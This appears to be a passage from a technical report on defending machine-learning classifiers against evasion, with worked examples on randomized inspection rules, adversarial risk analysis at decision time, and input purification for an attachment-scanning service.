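Suppose every file the attachment service receives fits one of three templates: A, which makes up 10% of traffic, B, which makes up 20%, and C, which makes up 70%. Malicious files are rare enough that these shares hardly change when attackers switch templates. An attacker who gets a malicious file through gains 10 with A, 6 with B and 3 with C, and gains nothing if the service inspects the file. The service can inspect 15% of traffic.

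With a fixed rule, the service can inspect only A, because B alone makes up 20% of traffic, which is more than the service can inspect. Attackers then switch to B and gain 6, while a third of the inspection capacity goes unused.

With a randomized rule, an attacker who sends template x gains v(x)(1 − q(x)) on average, where v(x) is what the template is worth. The operator wants to make the attacker's best option, u, as poor as possible:

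$$\begin{aligned}
\min_{q,u}\quad & u\\
\text{subject to}\quad & u \ge 10(1-q_A),\quad u \ge 6(1-q_B),\quad u \ge 3(1-q_C),\\
& 0.1\,q_A + 0.2\,q_B + 0.7\,q_C \le 0.15,\qquad 0 \le q_A, q_B, q_C \le 1.
\end{aligned}$$

As long as u stays above 3, inspecting C achieves nothing. A and B must be equally attractive at the optimum, because otherwise the operator could gain by moving inspections from one to the other. So q_A = 1 − u/10 and q_B = 1 − u/6, and the budget gives

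$$0.1\left(1-\tfrac{u}{10}\right) + 0.2\left(1-\tfrac{u}{6}\right) = 0.15 \quad\Rightarrow\quad u \approx 3.46,\;\; q_A \approx 0.65,\;\; q_B \approx 0.42.$$

The attacker's best gain falls from 6 to 3.46 with the same staff. Part of the drop comes from using the idle capacity. If the service always inspected A and spent the remaining 5% of traffic on a random quarter of B, the attacker would gain 4.5. The rest comes from inspecting A less often. Inspecting 40% of A makes it no more attractive than an uninspected B, so further inspections of A don't lower the attacker's best gain unless B becomes less attractive too.

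The same calculation for other budgets gives:

| Share of traffic inspected | q for A | q for B | q for C | Attacker's best gain | Best gain under a fixed rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4% | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 6.00 | 10 |
| 10% | 0.54 | 0.23 | 0 | 4.62 | 6 |
| 15% | 0.65 | 0.42 | 0 | 3.46 | 6 |
| 17% | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0 | 3.00 | 6 |
| 30% | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.16 | 2.53 | 3 |

Between 4% and 17%, each extra percentage point of inspection lowers the attacker's gain by 0.23. Above 17%, each extra point lowers the gain by only 0.04, because the service has to start inspecting the large template C. Randomizing also helps much less at 30%, where the service can inspect all of A and B.

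These numbers assume that inspection catches every attack. If it caught only 80%, the best rule would be to inspect A with probability 0.73 and B with 0.38, and the attacker would gain 4.15.

### From three templates to a billion inputs

Real attackers want different things, and each can alter an input in many ways. One way to write the general problem is

$$\begin{aligned}
\min_{q,u}\quad & \sum_i w_i u_i\\
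\text{subject to}\quad & u_i \ge V_i(x)\,(1-q(x)) \quad\text{for every attacker } i \text{ and input } x,\\
& \sum_x P(x)\,q(x) \le B,\qquad 0 \le q(x) \le 1.
\end{aligned}$$

V_i(x) is what attacker i gains by getting x through. This gain falls as x moves away from the input that attacker would ideally send. P(x) is the share of traffic that looks like x, B is the budget, and w_i is how common attacker i is. The trained model can supply the weights w_i. For example, a past file with a score of 0.62 can count as 0.62 of an attacker who wanted to send that file.

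The objective and constraints are all linear in the unknowns, so this is a linear program. Standard software solves linear programs efficiently, but this one is far too big. With only 30 yes-or-no features, there are more than a billion possible inputs, each with its own unknown q(x), and every attacker adds another billion inequalities. The 2015 proposal writes q in terms of parity functions to reduce the number of unknowns, and uses constraint generation to reduce the number of inequalities.

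**Parity functions.** Code each feature as +1 or −1. A parity function multiplies together the features in some set S, so its value is also +1 or −1. Any function f of such features has exactly one expansion as a weighted sum of parity functions:

$$f(x) = \sum_S \hat f(S)\prod_{i\in S} x_i, \qquad \hat f(S) = \mathbb{E}\Big[f(x)\prod_{i\in S}x_i\Big].$$

The average is over inputs in which every feature is equally likely to be +1 or −1. *Learning and Smoothed Analysis* (2009) gives a version for independent features that aren't balanced in this way.

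Suppose the service inspects 80% of files that contain a macro and come from a new sender, and 20% of all others. With x₁ for the macro and x₂ for the new sender,

$$q(x) = 0.35 + 0.15\,x_1 + 0.15\,x_2 + 0.15\,x_1x_2.$$

The rule gives 0.8 when both features are +1 and 0.2 otherwise. Four coefficients describe it even if the files have another 28 features, whereas listing q for every combination of the 30 features would take about a billion values. An operator who keeps every parity function of at most two of the 30 features needs 466 coefficients.

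Each coefficient is an average, so a program can estimate it from a sample. It is harder to find the few sets S whose coefficients are large, particularly for q, which nobody knows before solving the problem. Li and Vorobeychik developed a method for estimating a compact set of parity functions for this purpose. If this compact set omits a combination of features that matters to attackers, the rule will inspect some profitable inputs too rarely.

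**Constraint generation.** Most of the inequalities make no difference to the answer, because they describe attacks that no attacker would choose. Constraint generation adds an inequality only when an attacker would use it:

1. Start with a few inequalities, such as those for attacks the service has already seen.
2. Solve the small linear program for q.
3. Find each attacker's best response to that q, the input with the highest V_i(x)(1 − q(x)).
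4. If an attacker gains more than the program's u_i, add the inequality for that input and return to step 2. Otherwise stop.

In the three-template example, starting with the inequality for A alone gives q_A = 1 and u = 0. The attacker's best response is B, for a gain of 6. Adding the inequality for B gives the 3.46 solution. Against that solution, C would gain the attacker only 3, so the process stops without using C's inequality. Each round also limits how wrong the current answer can be, because the true optimum lies between the small program's u and the attacker's best gain against the current rule. After the first round, that range is 0 to 6.

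Step 3 can be hard. Li and Vorobeychik note that finding the evasion that takes the attacker the least effort is NP-hard even for a linear classifier with yes-or-no features, so no known method is fast in every case. An approximate search may stop too early and leave a profitable attack available.

They report extensive experiments supporting the 2015 approach. In 2018 they applied constraint generation to the harder problem of choosing the weights of a linear classifier that resists evasion. The exact method clearly beat several competing defences, but their retraining loop did nearly as well and scaled much better. Choosing q should be easier than choosing weights because the program for q has no binary variables, but the attacker's search remains a bottleneck in both.

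### When randomizing helps

A randomized rule works only if attackers must commit before they know the outcome. *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification* (2023) distinguishes two cases. In the first, people who want a favourable decision respond to the announced probabilities. In the second, the operator draws a rule at random and releases it, and people respond to that rule.

The difference is large in the template example. Suppose the operator picks a random number between 0 and 1 each morning and spends the day inspecting every template whose q exceeds it. The service then inspects A and B on 42% of days, only A on 23% and nothing on 35%. Each template is inspected with the right probability, and the service inspects 15% of traffic on average. But an attacker who could find out the day's rule would send C on the first kind of day, B on the second and A on the third, and would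 gain 6.12 on average, slightly more than under the fixed rule.

Drawing a new number for every file prevents this and keeps the workload steady. At 100,000 files a day, the number of inspections would swing between zero and 30,000 with a daily draw, but would rarely differ from 15,000 by more than a few hundred with separate draws.

### Randomizing a threshold

Operators can also randomize a single threshold, which requires no probability for each input. In Lisý, Kessl and Pevný (2014), in *Randomized Operating Point Selection in Adversarial Classification*, the running example is an attacker who guesses passwords on a server. More guesses per second bring more reward but also a greater risk that the intrusion detector will block the attacker's address. If D(t) is the chance that the operator's threshold is below an attack of strength t, the attacker expects

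$$(1-D(t))\,r(t) - D(t)\,p,$$

where r(t) is the reward for an undetected attack and p the penalty for getting caught.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the threshold is either 2 or 10 guesses per second, the attacker's reward equals the number of guesses, and the penalty for being caught is 2. Against a fixed threshold of 10, the attacker makes 10 guesses per second and is never caught. If the operator uses the strict threshold 70% of the time, guessing at 10 earns the attacker 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 2 = 1.6 on average, while guessing at 2 always earns 2. The attacker therefore does better by slowing down, even though the operator accepts the strict threshold's false alarms only 70% of the time.

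Lisý and colleagues also construct an artificial case in which the exact optimum requires infinitely many thresholds. A false alarm or a missed ordinary attack counts as a loss of 1, and strategic attackers outnumber ordinary ones two to one. An operator who ignored the strategic attackers would choose a threshold of 0.5 and expect a loss of 0.5. Strategic attackers would stay just within that threshold, raising the loss to 2.5. The best fixed threshold flags everything, for a loss of 1. By their formulas, the best random threshold reduces the loss to about 0.78. It flags everything half the time, is set at 0.5 two-fifths of the time, and falls between those two settings the rest of the time.

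For cost curves with the shape found in real data, at most 120 thresholds are enough to guarantee a result within 5% of the optimum. The method's weakness is that it reduces every attack to a single number, the attack's strength, so it cannot inspect one attack more often than another when both get the same score.

### Randomizing between two classifiers

Another option is to keep two trained classifiers and choose between them at random for each input. In the three-template example, the best probabilities were 0.65 and 0.42, but *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings* (Vorobeychik and Li, 2014) found that, with two classifiers, it is usually best to use each half the time or to use only one.

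The attacker watches the system's decisions and copies the rule as closely as possible. This works against a single classifier whenever the operator could learn that classifier efficiently, because the attacker can use the same learning method. Choosing randomly between two classifiers makes the copy less accurate. If the operator uses classifier 1 with probability p and classifier 2 otherwise, and the two disagree on a share Δ of inputs, the best copy is wrong on a share Δ·min(p, 1 − p) of inputs.

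The operator wants the attacker's copy to be inaccurate but the system's own decisions to be accurate. Let classifier 1 have the higher error rate, ε₁, let classifier 2 have ε₂, and let β be the weight on confusing the attacker. The operator's objective is

$$\max_{p}\;\; \beta\,\Delta\min(p,1-p) - (1-\beta)\big(p\,\varepsilon_1 + (1-p)\,\varepsilon_2\big).$$

This changes linearly with p up to p = ½, with slope βΔ − (1 − β)(ε₁ − ε₂). Beyond ½ it can only fall, because using the worse classifier more often then makes copying easier as well as raising the error rate. So the best p is ½ if the slope is positive and 0 if it is negative. With error rates of 6% and 4% and disagreement on 8% of inputs, an even mix is best whenever β exceeds 0.2. An operator who gives the two goals equal weight never loses by mixing evenly, since two classifiers' error rates can't differ by more than the share of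 inputs on which they disagree.

This objective measures how well attackers can copy the rule, not what they gain from attacking it. Vorobeychik and Li also modelled the attacks themselves, with similar results. An even mix was always best against highly targeted attacks, while the operator usually did better against indiscriminate ones by always using the more accurate classifier. The probabilities in the template example are uneven because templates differ in value and in how much inspection they need, and the operator can set each template's probability separately.

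They also tested copying on the Enron email collection, using two classifiers trained on separate halves of the features. Switching randomly between them made the attacker's copy much less accurate when the operator had little training data. With more data, the two classifiers became more alike and the advantage faded. In general, if every classifier in a mix is wrong on at most 1% of inputs, an attacker can learn to copy the mix with an error of about 2% or less. A service with two very accurate models therefore gains little secrecy by switching between them.

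Rota Bulò, Biggio and colleagues (2016), in *Randomized Prediction Games for Adversarial Machine Learning*, go further and draw the classifier's weights at random from a distribution chosen to resist evasion. An attacker who doesn't know the exact weights has to change an input more to have the same chance of success. They report a better balance between detection and false alarms than earlier secure classifiers did on handwritten digits, spam and PDF malware, even against attacks that differed from the ones the classifier was designed for. But the operator has to train this distribution, so the method still requires changing the model.

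### When the operator doesn't know what attackers want

The linear program requires knowing what each input is worth to each attacker. *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings Under Uncertainty* (Roussillon and Loiseau, 2021) instead uses a list of possible attacker types and a probability for each. It also replaces the fixed inspection budget with a penalty for each false alarm.

If a type-i attacker gains U_i(v) from an undetected input v and loses L_i(v) when caught, and the operator detects v with probability π(v), the attacker expects

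$$U_i(v) - \pi(v)\,\big(U_i(v) + L_i(v)\big).$$

The operator's loss is the attackers' average gain, weighted by how common attacks are, plus the loss from false alarms. In the template example, suppose that 1% of traffic is malicious and that inspecting a legitimate file causes a loss of 0.1, a hundredth of what the attacker gains from A. The best rule then inspects A with probability 0.70 and B with probability 0.50, so it inspects 17% of traffic. If inspecting a legitimate file caused a loss of 0.5 instead, the best rule would inspect only A, with probability 0.40.

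Roussillon and Loiseau's main result is that the optimal rule in their general game has only a few parameters, however many possible inputs there are. In the template example, the only parameter is the attacker's best gain u. Each probability is then q(x) = max(0, 1 − u/v(x)), the lowest that holds the attacker to u. An operator can search over these few parameters instead of a billion values of q, which makes the method an alternative to parity functions. The operator can also learn the parameters from labelled data without knowing the exact distribution of legitimate traffic. Roussillon and Loiseau illustrate the method with simulations, including a credit-card fraud game built from real transactions.

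The method still requires a formula for the value of every input to each type of attacker. A wrong guess about how common the types are may make no difference or a large one. Suppose that some attackers gain 2 from A, 8 from B and 3 from C, while the rest have the original values. If the operator can inspect 15% of traffic, the original rule remains the best one until the new type makes up about 71% of attackers. Above that share, the best rule abruptly changes to inspecting A with probability 0.25 and B with probability 0.625. If the operator switched to this rule by mistake, attackers of the original type would gain 7.5, more than under the fixed rule.

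Naveiro and colleagues use adversarial risk analysis, which similarly treats the attacker's preferences and beliefs as uncertain instead of assuming that both sides know them.

Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2016), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, studied an earlier version of this game with a single known attacker. They found that the operator must randomize, and only among rules that flag everything worth more than some amount to the attacker. The daily draw in the template example has this form, since it flags A and B, only A, or nothing. These rules rank files by their value to the attacker, whereas an ordinary score threshold ranks them by how suspicious they look, so a file with a modest score may deserve frequent inspection if a successful attack with it would be very profitable.

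They also predict that attackers will imitate normal traffic, but only the most profitable part of it. In the template example, attackers at equilibrium would send A 23% of the time and B 77%. With any other mix, the operator could do better by concentrating inspections on one template. Attackers would send B more often, even though A is worth more, because the operator has to inspect twice as much traffic to cover B.

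### Which costs remain

An operator who sets decisions separately from the model's score can change the decision rule without adversarial training or new weights. Existing scores keep their meaning, so other programs and customers that rely on them don't need to adjust. If attackers' aims haven't changed, the operator can also respond sooner, because a new decision rule doesn't require newly labelled examples.

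The operator still has to build a model of the attackers, solve for q again when traffic, staffing or the attackers' aims change, and test each new rule before using it. The classifier also needs its usual updates to keep up with concept drift.

Inspection is likely to be the largest cost. Inspecting 15% of 100,000 daily attachments means 15,000 files a day. At the $5 per file used earlier, having analysts examine them all would cost $75,000 a day, nearly nine times the $8,640 estimate for one adversarial training release. A sandbox that takes five seconds per file would need only about 21 hours of machine time a day. A randomized rule on this scale therefore makes sense for automated inspection, but analysts can handle only a small part of the traffic.

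The workload also depends on what attackers send. If a large campaign made up 10% of traffic and used only template A, the same rule would send 20% of files for inspection instead of 15%. The operator would need spare capacity or would have to lower the inspection probabilities during the campaign, when attackers would gain most from the reduction.

### Whether past attacks show what attackers want

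Li and Vorobeychik treat each malicious example in the training data as a revealed preference, meaning the input its sender would choose if there were no classifier. This is reasonable for attacks collected before the operator started filtering, but later attacks already reflect the filter. If the service had always inspected A, its records would contain mostly attacks that used B. An optimiser that treated B as the attackers' preference and A as worthless to them would stop inspecting A, and attackers could return to it for the full gain of 10. An operator can try to infer what these attackers would have sent without the filter, but this requires a model of how attackers respond.

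Varying the defence helps an operator learn what attackers prefer. *Learning and Planning in the Feature Deception Problem* (Shi, Procaccia and colleagues, 2019) studies defenders who disguise their systems to mislead attackers, and finds that a modest number of different disguises gives enough data to learn the attackers' preferences. An operator could similarly try several inspection rules and record how the attacks change. *Identifying Adversary Characteristics from an Observed Attack* (Choi, Alfeld and Ma, 2026) proposes a framework for inferring an attacker's characteristics from an attack.

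Attackers may also mislead the operator deliberately. In *Decoding the Imitation Security Game*, Nguyen, Vu and colleagues consider defenders who learn from past attacks, such as rangers who use the snares they find to predict where poachers will go. An attacker can choose its attacks so that the defender learns the wrong lesson. An attacker of the attachment service would have to use B for a while, at some loss, until the operator moved inspections away from A. That seems worthwhile only for an attacker who accounts for much of the malicious traffic and expects to keep attacking.

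The rule in the template example never inspects C, so the operator would have trouble noticing a mistake about it. If C were worth 8 to some attackers, they would gain the full 8. Inspecting a random 1% of C, which is 0.7% of all traffic, would raise the original attacker's best gain only from 3.46 to 3.62. It would help guard against such a mistake and give the operator unbiased data about the largest part of the traffic.

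### Attackers who don't respond

The evidence on real attackers suggests that many of them reuse old tricks, while the linear program assumes that each one finds the best response. Overestimating attackers' skill can weaken the defense. If an attacker always sends A out of habit, a rule that always inspects A leaves that attacker nothing, but the randomized rule leaves 3.46.

If more than about 23% of attackers always send A, the operator does better to inspect all of A and use the remaining inspections on B. Lisý and colleagues include attackers who ignore the detector's settings, and in the general linear program an operator can add an attacker type that gains only from A. Either way, the operator must estimate how many attackers adapt by watching what happens to attacks after the rule changes.

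### Treating identical inputs differently

Under the 15% rule, the service inspects 42% of legitimate files that use template B and delivers the rest at once. Two customers who send the same invoice may therefore be treated differently for no reason either can discover. This seems acceptable if inspection means a few minutes in a sandbox. It is much harder to defend if the service blocks a payment or removes a post, because the person affected may ask for an explanation or appeal. An operator can limit the problem by randomizing only the inspection and basing the final verdict on the result.

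Customers who use template A also bear the most delay, because the service inspects 65% of their files and no files that use C. It does this because of what attackers could gain with A, not because of anything these customers did. Randomizing doesn't create this inequality, since a fixed rule that always inspected A would treat them even worse. Randomizing shifts some of the burden to customers who use B.

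The operator can compute the random number from the file's contents and a secret key, so that every exact copy of a file gets the same decision. But an attacker who finds a version that gets through could then reuse it.

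## Correcting for the attacker when each decision is made

A randomized rule spreads inspections over the files that attackers might send. Another kind of decision layer tries to infer what each incoming file looked like before anyone altered it. It uses adversarial risk analysis, a method for making decisions against an opponent whose aims and beliefs are unknown. The decision maker assigns probabilities to those aims and beliefs and works out what the opponent would do in each case, which gives a probability for each possible attack.

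An operator who uses this method trains the classifier in the ordinary way and does not change it afterward. When a file arrives, the decision layer estimates the likelihood of every original that an attacker could have turned into it, then picks the action with the highest expected utility.

### The decision formula

Naveiro and colleagues assume that attackers alter only malicious inputs. If x′ is the input that arrives, their rule chooses the action

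$$a^*(x')=\arg\max_a\Big[u(a,+)\,p(+)\sum_{x\in X(x')}p(x\to x')\,p(x\mid +)\;+\;u(a,-)\,p(-)\,p(x'\mid -)\Big].$$

The signs + and − stand for malicious and legitimate files, p(+) and p(−) are their shares of traffic, and u(a, y) is the utility of taking action a on a file of class y. The set X(x′) contains the possible originals of x′, including x′ itself. For each original x, p(x|+) is the share of malicious files that are x before any attack, and p(x→x′) is the chance that an attacker who starts with x turns it into x′. The legitimate half of the formula has no sum because legitimate senders don't disguise their files.

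In this made-up example, 100,000 attachments arrive in a day, 1,000 of them malicious. Plain invoices make up 5% of the legitimate files (4,950) and 2% of the malicious ones (20). Invoices with a script make up 1% of the legitimate files (990) and 30% of the malicious ones (300). The operator believes attackers hide the script 60% of the time. Holding a legitimate file costs $5, and delivering a malicious one costs $200.

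A plain invoice arrives. It may have looked like this from the start, or an attacker may have hidden a script in it. A model trained on unaltered files accounts only for the first possibility and estimates a 20 in 4,970 chance, or 0.4%, that the invoice is malicious. Delivering it would cost $0.80 on average and holding it $4.98, so the service delivers it. The corrected calculation adds the 180 malicious invoices with hidden scripts, which raises the chance to 200 in 5,150, or 3.9%. Delivering the invoice would now cost $7.77 on average and holding it $4.81, so the service holds it.

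The answer depends on the 60%. If attackers hid fewer than about 35% of their scripts, delivering the invoice would be cheaper.

The correction also lowers the estimated risk of some files. Because attackers hide most of their scripts, an invoice with a visible script is less likely to be malicious than the model estimates. The correction lowers that estimate from 23% to 11%.

### Simulating an attacker with unknown aims

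The attack probability p(x→x′) has to come from somewhere. Naveiro and colleagues estimate it by simulation, for each possible original x:

1. Draw an attacker at random, with a gain from getting through, a loss from being caught, a cost for each change, a taste for risk, and a belief about how likely each altered version is to be caught.
2. Find the alteration that this attacker would like best, with "no change" as one of the options.
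3. Repeat this K times. The share of simulated attackers who produce x′ is the estimate of p(x→x′).

The attacker's belief about detection is the hardest part to model. It depends on what the attacker thinks the classifier will do, which depends on what the classifier's operator expects the attacker to do, and so on. Naveiro and colleagues stop after one round by centring the attacker's belief on the classifier's own probability and letting the operator choose how widely that belief varies.

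The 2004 game by Dalvi and colleagues, which started this line of research, assumes that each side knows all the other's parameters. The attacker's choice for each original is then certain, so every p(x→x′) is either 0 or 1, and the 60% in the invoice example would have to be 0% or 100%. *Contributions to Large Scale Bayesian Inference and Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021) shows that the formula above reduces to the one in that game when both sides have full knowledge. *Perspectives on Adversarial Classification* (Rios Insua, Naveiro and Gallego, 2020) calls such assumptions untenable in security.

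Naveiro and colleagues tested both approaches against attackers whose beliefs about detection differed from the assumed ones. When the difference was small, the two did about equally well, and allowing for too much uncertainty lowered accuracy. When it was large, the game's solution got worse, while the version that allows for uncertainty stayed above 87% accuracy in every test. But all these attackers inserted words into spam. If an attacker does something the operator hasn't thought of, the original isn't in the set X(x′), so the correction can't find it.

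### Results on spam and the cost of each email

The main spam test used 4,601 emails, each represented by which of 54 words it contained. The classifier was naive Bayes, which estimates how common each word is in spam and in legitimate mail. The attacker could add one word to each spam message. The table shows the results when the decision layer checks only a random sample of the possible originals to save time.

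| Originals considered | Accuracy under attack | False-positive rate | Spam missed | Median speed-up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 91.9% | 1.9% | 17.7% | 1 |
| Three-quarters | 91.2% | 3.2% | 17.4% | 1.3 |
| Half | 90.5% | 2.7% | 19.9% | 2.0 |
| A quarter | 88.5% | 2.1% | 26.0% | 3.7 |
| No correction | 76.1% | 6.8% | 50.0% | – |

(The paper prints the last false-positive rate as 68%, but only 6.8% fits its accuracy figure.)

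The corrected classifier did better on attacked mail than the uncorrected one did on clean mail, mostly because it raised fewer false alarms. As with the invoice with a visible script, a spammer would probably have disguised a message that looks so much like spam, so the message may be legitimate. This benefit depends on spammers adapting. They all did in the test, but field evidence suggests that many attackers don't, and a service that trusted the correction would then be too lenient with obvious spam.

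On the Enron email collection, the correction raised accuracy from 53% to 82% when the attacker inserted two words. It still flagged 13% of legitimate messages, far too many for a real mail service.

Each decision requires simulating K attackers for every possible original. An email that contains 10 of the 54 words has 11 possible originals if the attacker adds at most one word. The test used 1,000 simulated attackers for each original, and each attacker compares about 45 options, so one email requires roughly 500,000 comparisons.

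Naveiro and colleagues also stop the calculation once the evidence for spam is strong enough, which brought the average speed-up with half the originals to 5.3. But the calculation stops early only for messages it flags, so in a stream where 99% of files are legitimate, nearly every file would need the full calculation. Running the work on 16 processor cores made it almost five times faster but did not reduce the total amount of computation.

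An operator could save more computation by first setting every attack probability p(x→x′) to 1, its maximum. If the file would still be delivered, the simulation can't change the decision and the operator can skip it.

### Sampling possible originals

The formula needs to know how common each input is among malicious files. A naive Bayes classifier supplies this, but most modern classifiers only give a score. Gallego, Naveiro and colleagues (2024), in *Protecting Classifiers from Attacks*, get around the problem with approximate Bayesian computation, which finds likely originals by trial and error. For the attachment service, it could work like this:

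1. Draw a file and its label from clean data.
2. If the file is malicious, draw a random attacker and make the change that this attacker would choose. If it is legitimate, leave it alone.
3. Keep the draw if the result closely matches the file that arrived.
4. Repeat until there are enough matches.
5. Take the action with the highest average utility over the matches.

In the invoice example, about one draw in 19 would match, so 100 matches would take about 1,900 draws. About four of the 100 would be malicious, in line with the 3.9% above. With dozens of features, exact matches become so rare that the operator has to accept looser matches, some of which are not plausible originals.

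### Why the computation moved into training

The number of possible originals grows quickly with the number of features the attacker can change. With 54 yes-or-no features, there are 55 possible originals if the attacker can change at most one feature, 342,541 for up to four, and about 18 quadrillion for all 54. A small image has 784 pixels with 256 levels each, which gives far too many originals to list. Sampling them instead takes too long for services that need fast answers from large models.

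For such cases, *Contributions to Large Scale Bayesian Inference and Adversarial Machine Learning* simulates the attacker during training instead. The training program attacks half the examples and leaves the rest clean. Its attack is similar to PGD, but adds random noise at each step and can also vary the size and number of steps. The program also keeps several versions of the weights to represent the attacker's uncertainty about the model, and averages their predictions.

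In a spam test, two classifiers trained this way scored 94.6% and 96.0% on attacked mail, compared with 93.1% and 93.7% for the ordinary versions on clean mail. On handwritten digits, the method kept more accuracy than standard adversarial training, and its lead grew as the attacks got stronger. Because the method is a form of adversarial training, the operator again has to generate attacks, retrain the classifier and release the changed model. Scoring also takes more computation, since the spam test averaged five versions of the weights for every message.

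### Two defences from one framework

*A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua, 2025) derives two defences, one used during training and one during operation, from a probability distribution over what the attacker will turn each input into. The training defence teaches the model to give the right answer for altered inputs, and it becomes ordinary adversarial training if the attacker always makes the single worst change. The operation defence leaves training unchanged and infers the original input. Arce and colleagues prove that the two generally give different predictions, so choosing between them affects the classifier's output as well as when the computing is done.

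The operation defence uses the training examples as its candidate originals:

$$\text{prediction}(y)=\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s}\left[\frac{\sum_{i} w_{si}\,p(y\mid x_i,\theta_s)}{\sum_{i} w_{si}}\right],\qquad w_{si}=p(x'\mid x_i,\theta_s).$$

Here θ_s is one of S sampled versions of the model's weights, and x_i is one of N training examples. The weight w_si is large if an attacker would be likely to turn x_i into the input that arrived. The prediction is the average of the model's answers for the training examples, weighted by w_si. An adaptive variant also gives more influence to the sampled models that best explain the new input.

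Averaging the model's answers makes sense if attackers may alter inputs of any class, as with images. In the invoice example, they alter only malicious files, so alteration is evidence that a file is malicious. Averaging the scores of the originals would give the plain invoice a 1.2% chance of being malicious instead of 3.9%, and the service would deliver it. An operator who uses this formula for malware needs separate attack probabilities for malicious and legitimate files.

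Arce and colleagues tested both defences on handwritten digits, with a limit on the total change to each image. The last column shows an attack that both misleads the model and makes it less certain.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | One-step PGD | 50-step PGD | Combined attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 96% | 32% | 6% | 53% |
| Standard adversarial training | 87% | 44% | 14% | 60% |
| During training, mixed random attacks | 97% | 86% | 70% | 87% |
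| During training, attacks from a second network | 96% | 81% | 60% | 83% |
| During operation, basic | 87% | 80% | 77% | 85% |
| During operation, adaptive | 89% | 83% | 81% | 84% |

The adaptive operation defence was the most accurate against the 50-step attack, 11 points above mixed-attack training, but its clean accuracy was 8 points lower. By the break-even formula for lost accuracy, it would make fewer errors than mixed-attack training only if attackers used the 50-step attack on more than 42% of inputs.

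Standard adversarial training looks unusually weak here, probably because it used one-step attacks. Adding random noise to the same attacks raised accuracy against 50-step PGD from 14% to 67%. Part of that gain may have come from the noise keeping one-step training from collapsing.

The operation defence also produces unreliable probabilities, which matters for a decision layer because expected utility depends on the probabilities and not only on which class ranks first. Arce and colleagues measure the quality of the probabilities by the average negative logarithm of the probability given to the right answer, where lower is better. On clean images this was 0.12 for the undefended model, 0.22 after mixed-attack training and 3.46 for the adaptive operation defence. Because 89% of the defence's answers were correct, a score this high means it was very confident in many of its mistakes. An operator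 would have to recalibrate its probabilities before using them to weigh a missed file against a false alarm.

The two defences performed more similarly on small tabular datasets. Without a defence, 50-step PGD raised the typical error in predicting a wine's quality rating from 0.75 to 15.19. The error was 1.11 with the adaptive operation defence, whether or not there was an attack, while mixed-attack training had an error of 0.74 on clean data and 1.09 under attack. In predicting buildings' energy use, the operation defence had a lower error than mixed-attack training under the combined attack (3.17 compared with 4.69), but again a higher error on clean data.

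### Time and memory

Arce and colleagues timed the most compute-intensive defence of each kind on one A100 processor. They measured training time per update on a batch of examples and decision time per input.

| Data | Ordinary decision (ms) | Adaptive operation defence (ms) | Ordinary training (ms) | Mixed-attack training (ms) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Handwritten digits | 1.60 | 2,470 | 2.48 | 4.69 |
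| California housing | 0.62 | 3.44 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Energy efficiency | 0.65 | 3.47 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Wine quality | 0.63 | 3.39 | 0.75 | 0.70 |

For the digits, the training defence nearly doubled the training time, while the operation defence made each decision about 1,500 times slower. Over 100,000 updates, the training defence would add 221 seconds, which the operation defence adds in about 90 decisions. On the three small data sets, the operation defence made decisions take about five times as long. Training with attacks was slightly faster there than training without them, which Arce and colleagues attribute to better-optimised code.

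The operation defence also needs the training data at decision time. An ordinary model needs only its weights after training, but with this defence every machine that makes decisions has to hold the candidate originals in memory. For 3 million Windows programs in the EMBER2024 format, they take up about 31 gigabytes at four bytes per number. The defence may also require keeping data from customers' files on many production machines.

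Arce and colleagues reduce the memory needed by using a random sample of 100 training examples, with five versions of the weights. That works for ten digits, because each digit gets about ten examples. In a mail stream where one file in a hundred is malicious, a random sample of 100 would include about one malicious file, so the operator would have to sample the classes separately and correct for the changed proportions.

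### When paying per decision is cheaper

Let n be the number of decisions between one model release and the next, c the extra cost of each decision, and T the extra cost of hardening each release. Correcting each decision is cheaper if

$$n\,c < T.$$

For the attachment service, the fuller estimate of a hardened training run was $8,640, which is $8,440 more than an ordinary run. At $2 per GPU-hour and the speed measured on digits, the operation defence adds about 0.14 cents per decision, so it matches the extra cost of hardened training after about 6 million decisions. A service that scans 10 million files a day would reach that point within 15 hours. It would need about 290 processors running continuously, which would cost $411,000 a month. At the speed measured on the small data sets, the same traffic would cost about $470 a month, much less than the hardened training run.

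A malware detector is probably closer to the expensive end, because it uses hundreds or thousands of features, while the small data sets have about ten. The service could correct only the 1% of files with the least certain scores, which would cut even the higher price to $4,100 a month. But it would then miss attackers who had pushed their files' scores well below that range.

Lost accuracy can easily cost more than the computing. Suppose a bank checks 50,000 large transfers a month. Even at the higher price, correcting every decision would cost about $70. If the correction also lowered clean accuracy by 7 percentage points, as it did on the digits, the bank would have about 3,500 more errors, which would cost $17,500 at $5 each.

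Correcting for the attacker at each decision is easiest to justify when attackers can change only a few known features, because the operator can then use the exact formula instead of sampling. In the phishing benchmark, three features accounted for most of the easiest evasive changes. Each has three possible values, so any website has at most 27 possible original versions. Naveiro and colleagues also suggest computing some attack probabilities in advance and fitting a regression to estimate the rest, which would remove most of the simulation needed at decision time. If attackers found a fourth feature to change, the operator would have to recompute those probabilities but could leave the classifier unchanged.

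## Adding filters before and after an unchanged model

The operation defence that Arce and colleagues tested searches stored training examples for the likely original version of an input. A generative model can instead reconstruct a clean version directly, so production machines don't have to store the training data. Operators can also add other components before, beside or after a classifier. Unlike Gmail's keyed scrambling, these leave the classifier's weights unchanged. Most need their own training, and all add computation while the service runs.

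### Cleaning the input with a generative model

The usual cleaner is a diffusion model, which learns to remove random noise from images. DiffPure, a method from 2022, first adds enough noise to an image to mask the attacker's small changes. It then removes the noise in many small steps and passes the result to the classifier. Training the diffusion model doesn't require examples of attacked images.

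In *Test-Time Adversarial Defense with Opposite Adversarial Path and High Attack Time Cost*, Yeh, Yu and Lu (2025) argue that a cleaned image can look right and still carry part of the attack. They add a small network that pushes the image past its original, unattacked version, in the direction that makes the classifier more confident of the right answer. Only this network needs training, but it trains on attacked images, so the operator still has to generate attacks.

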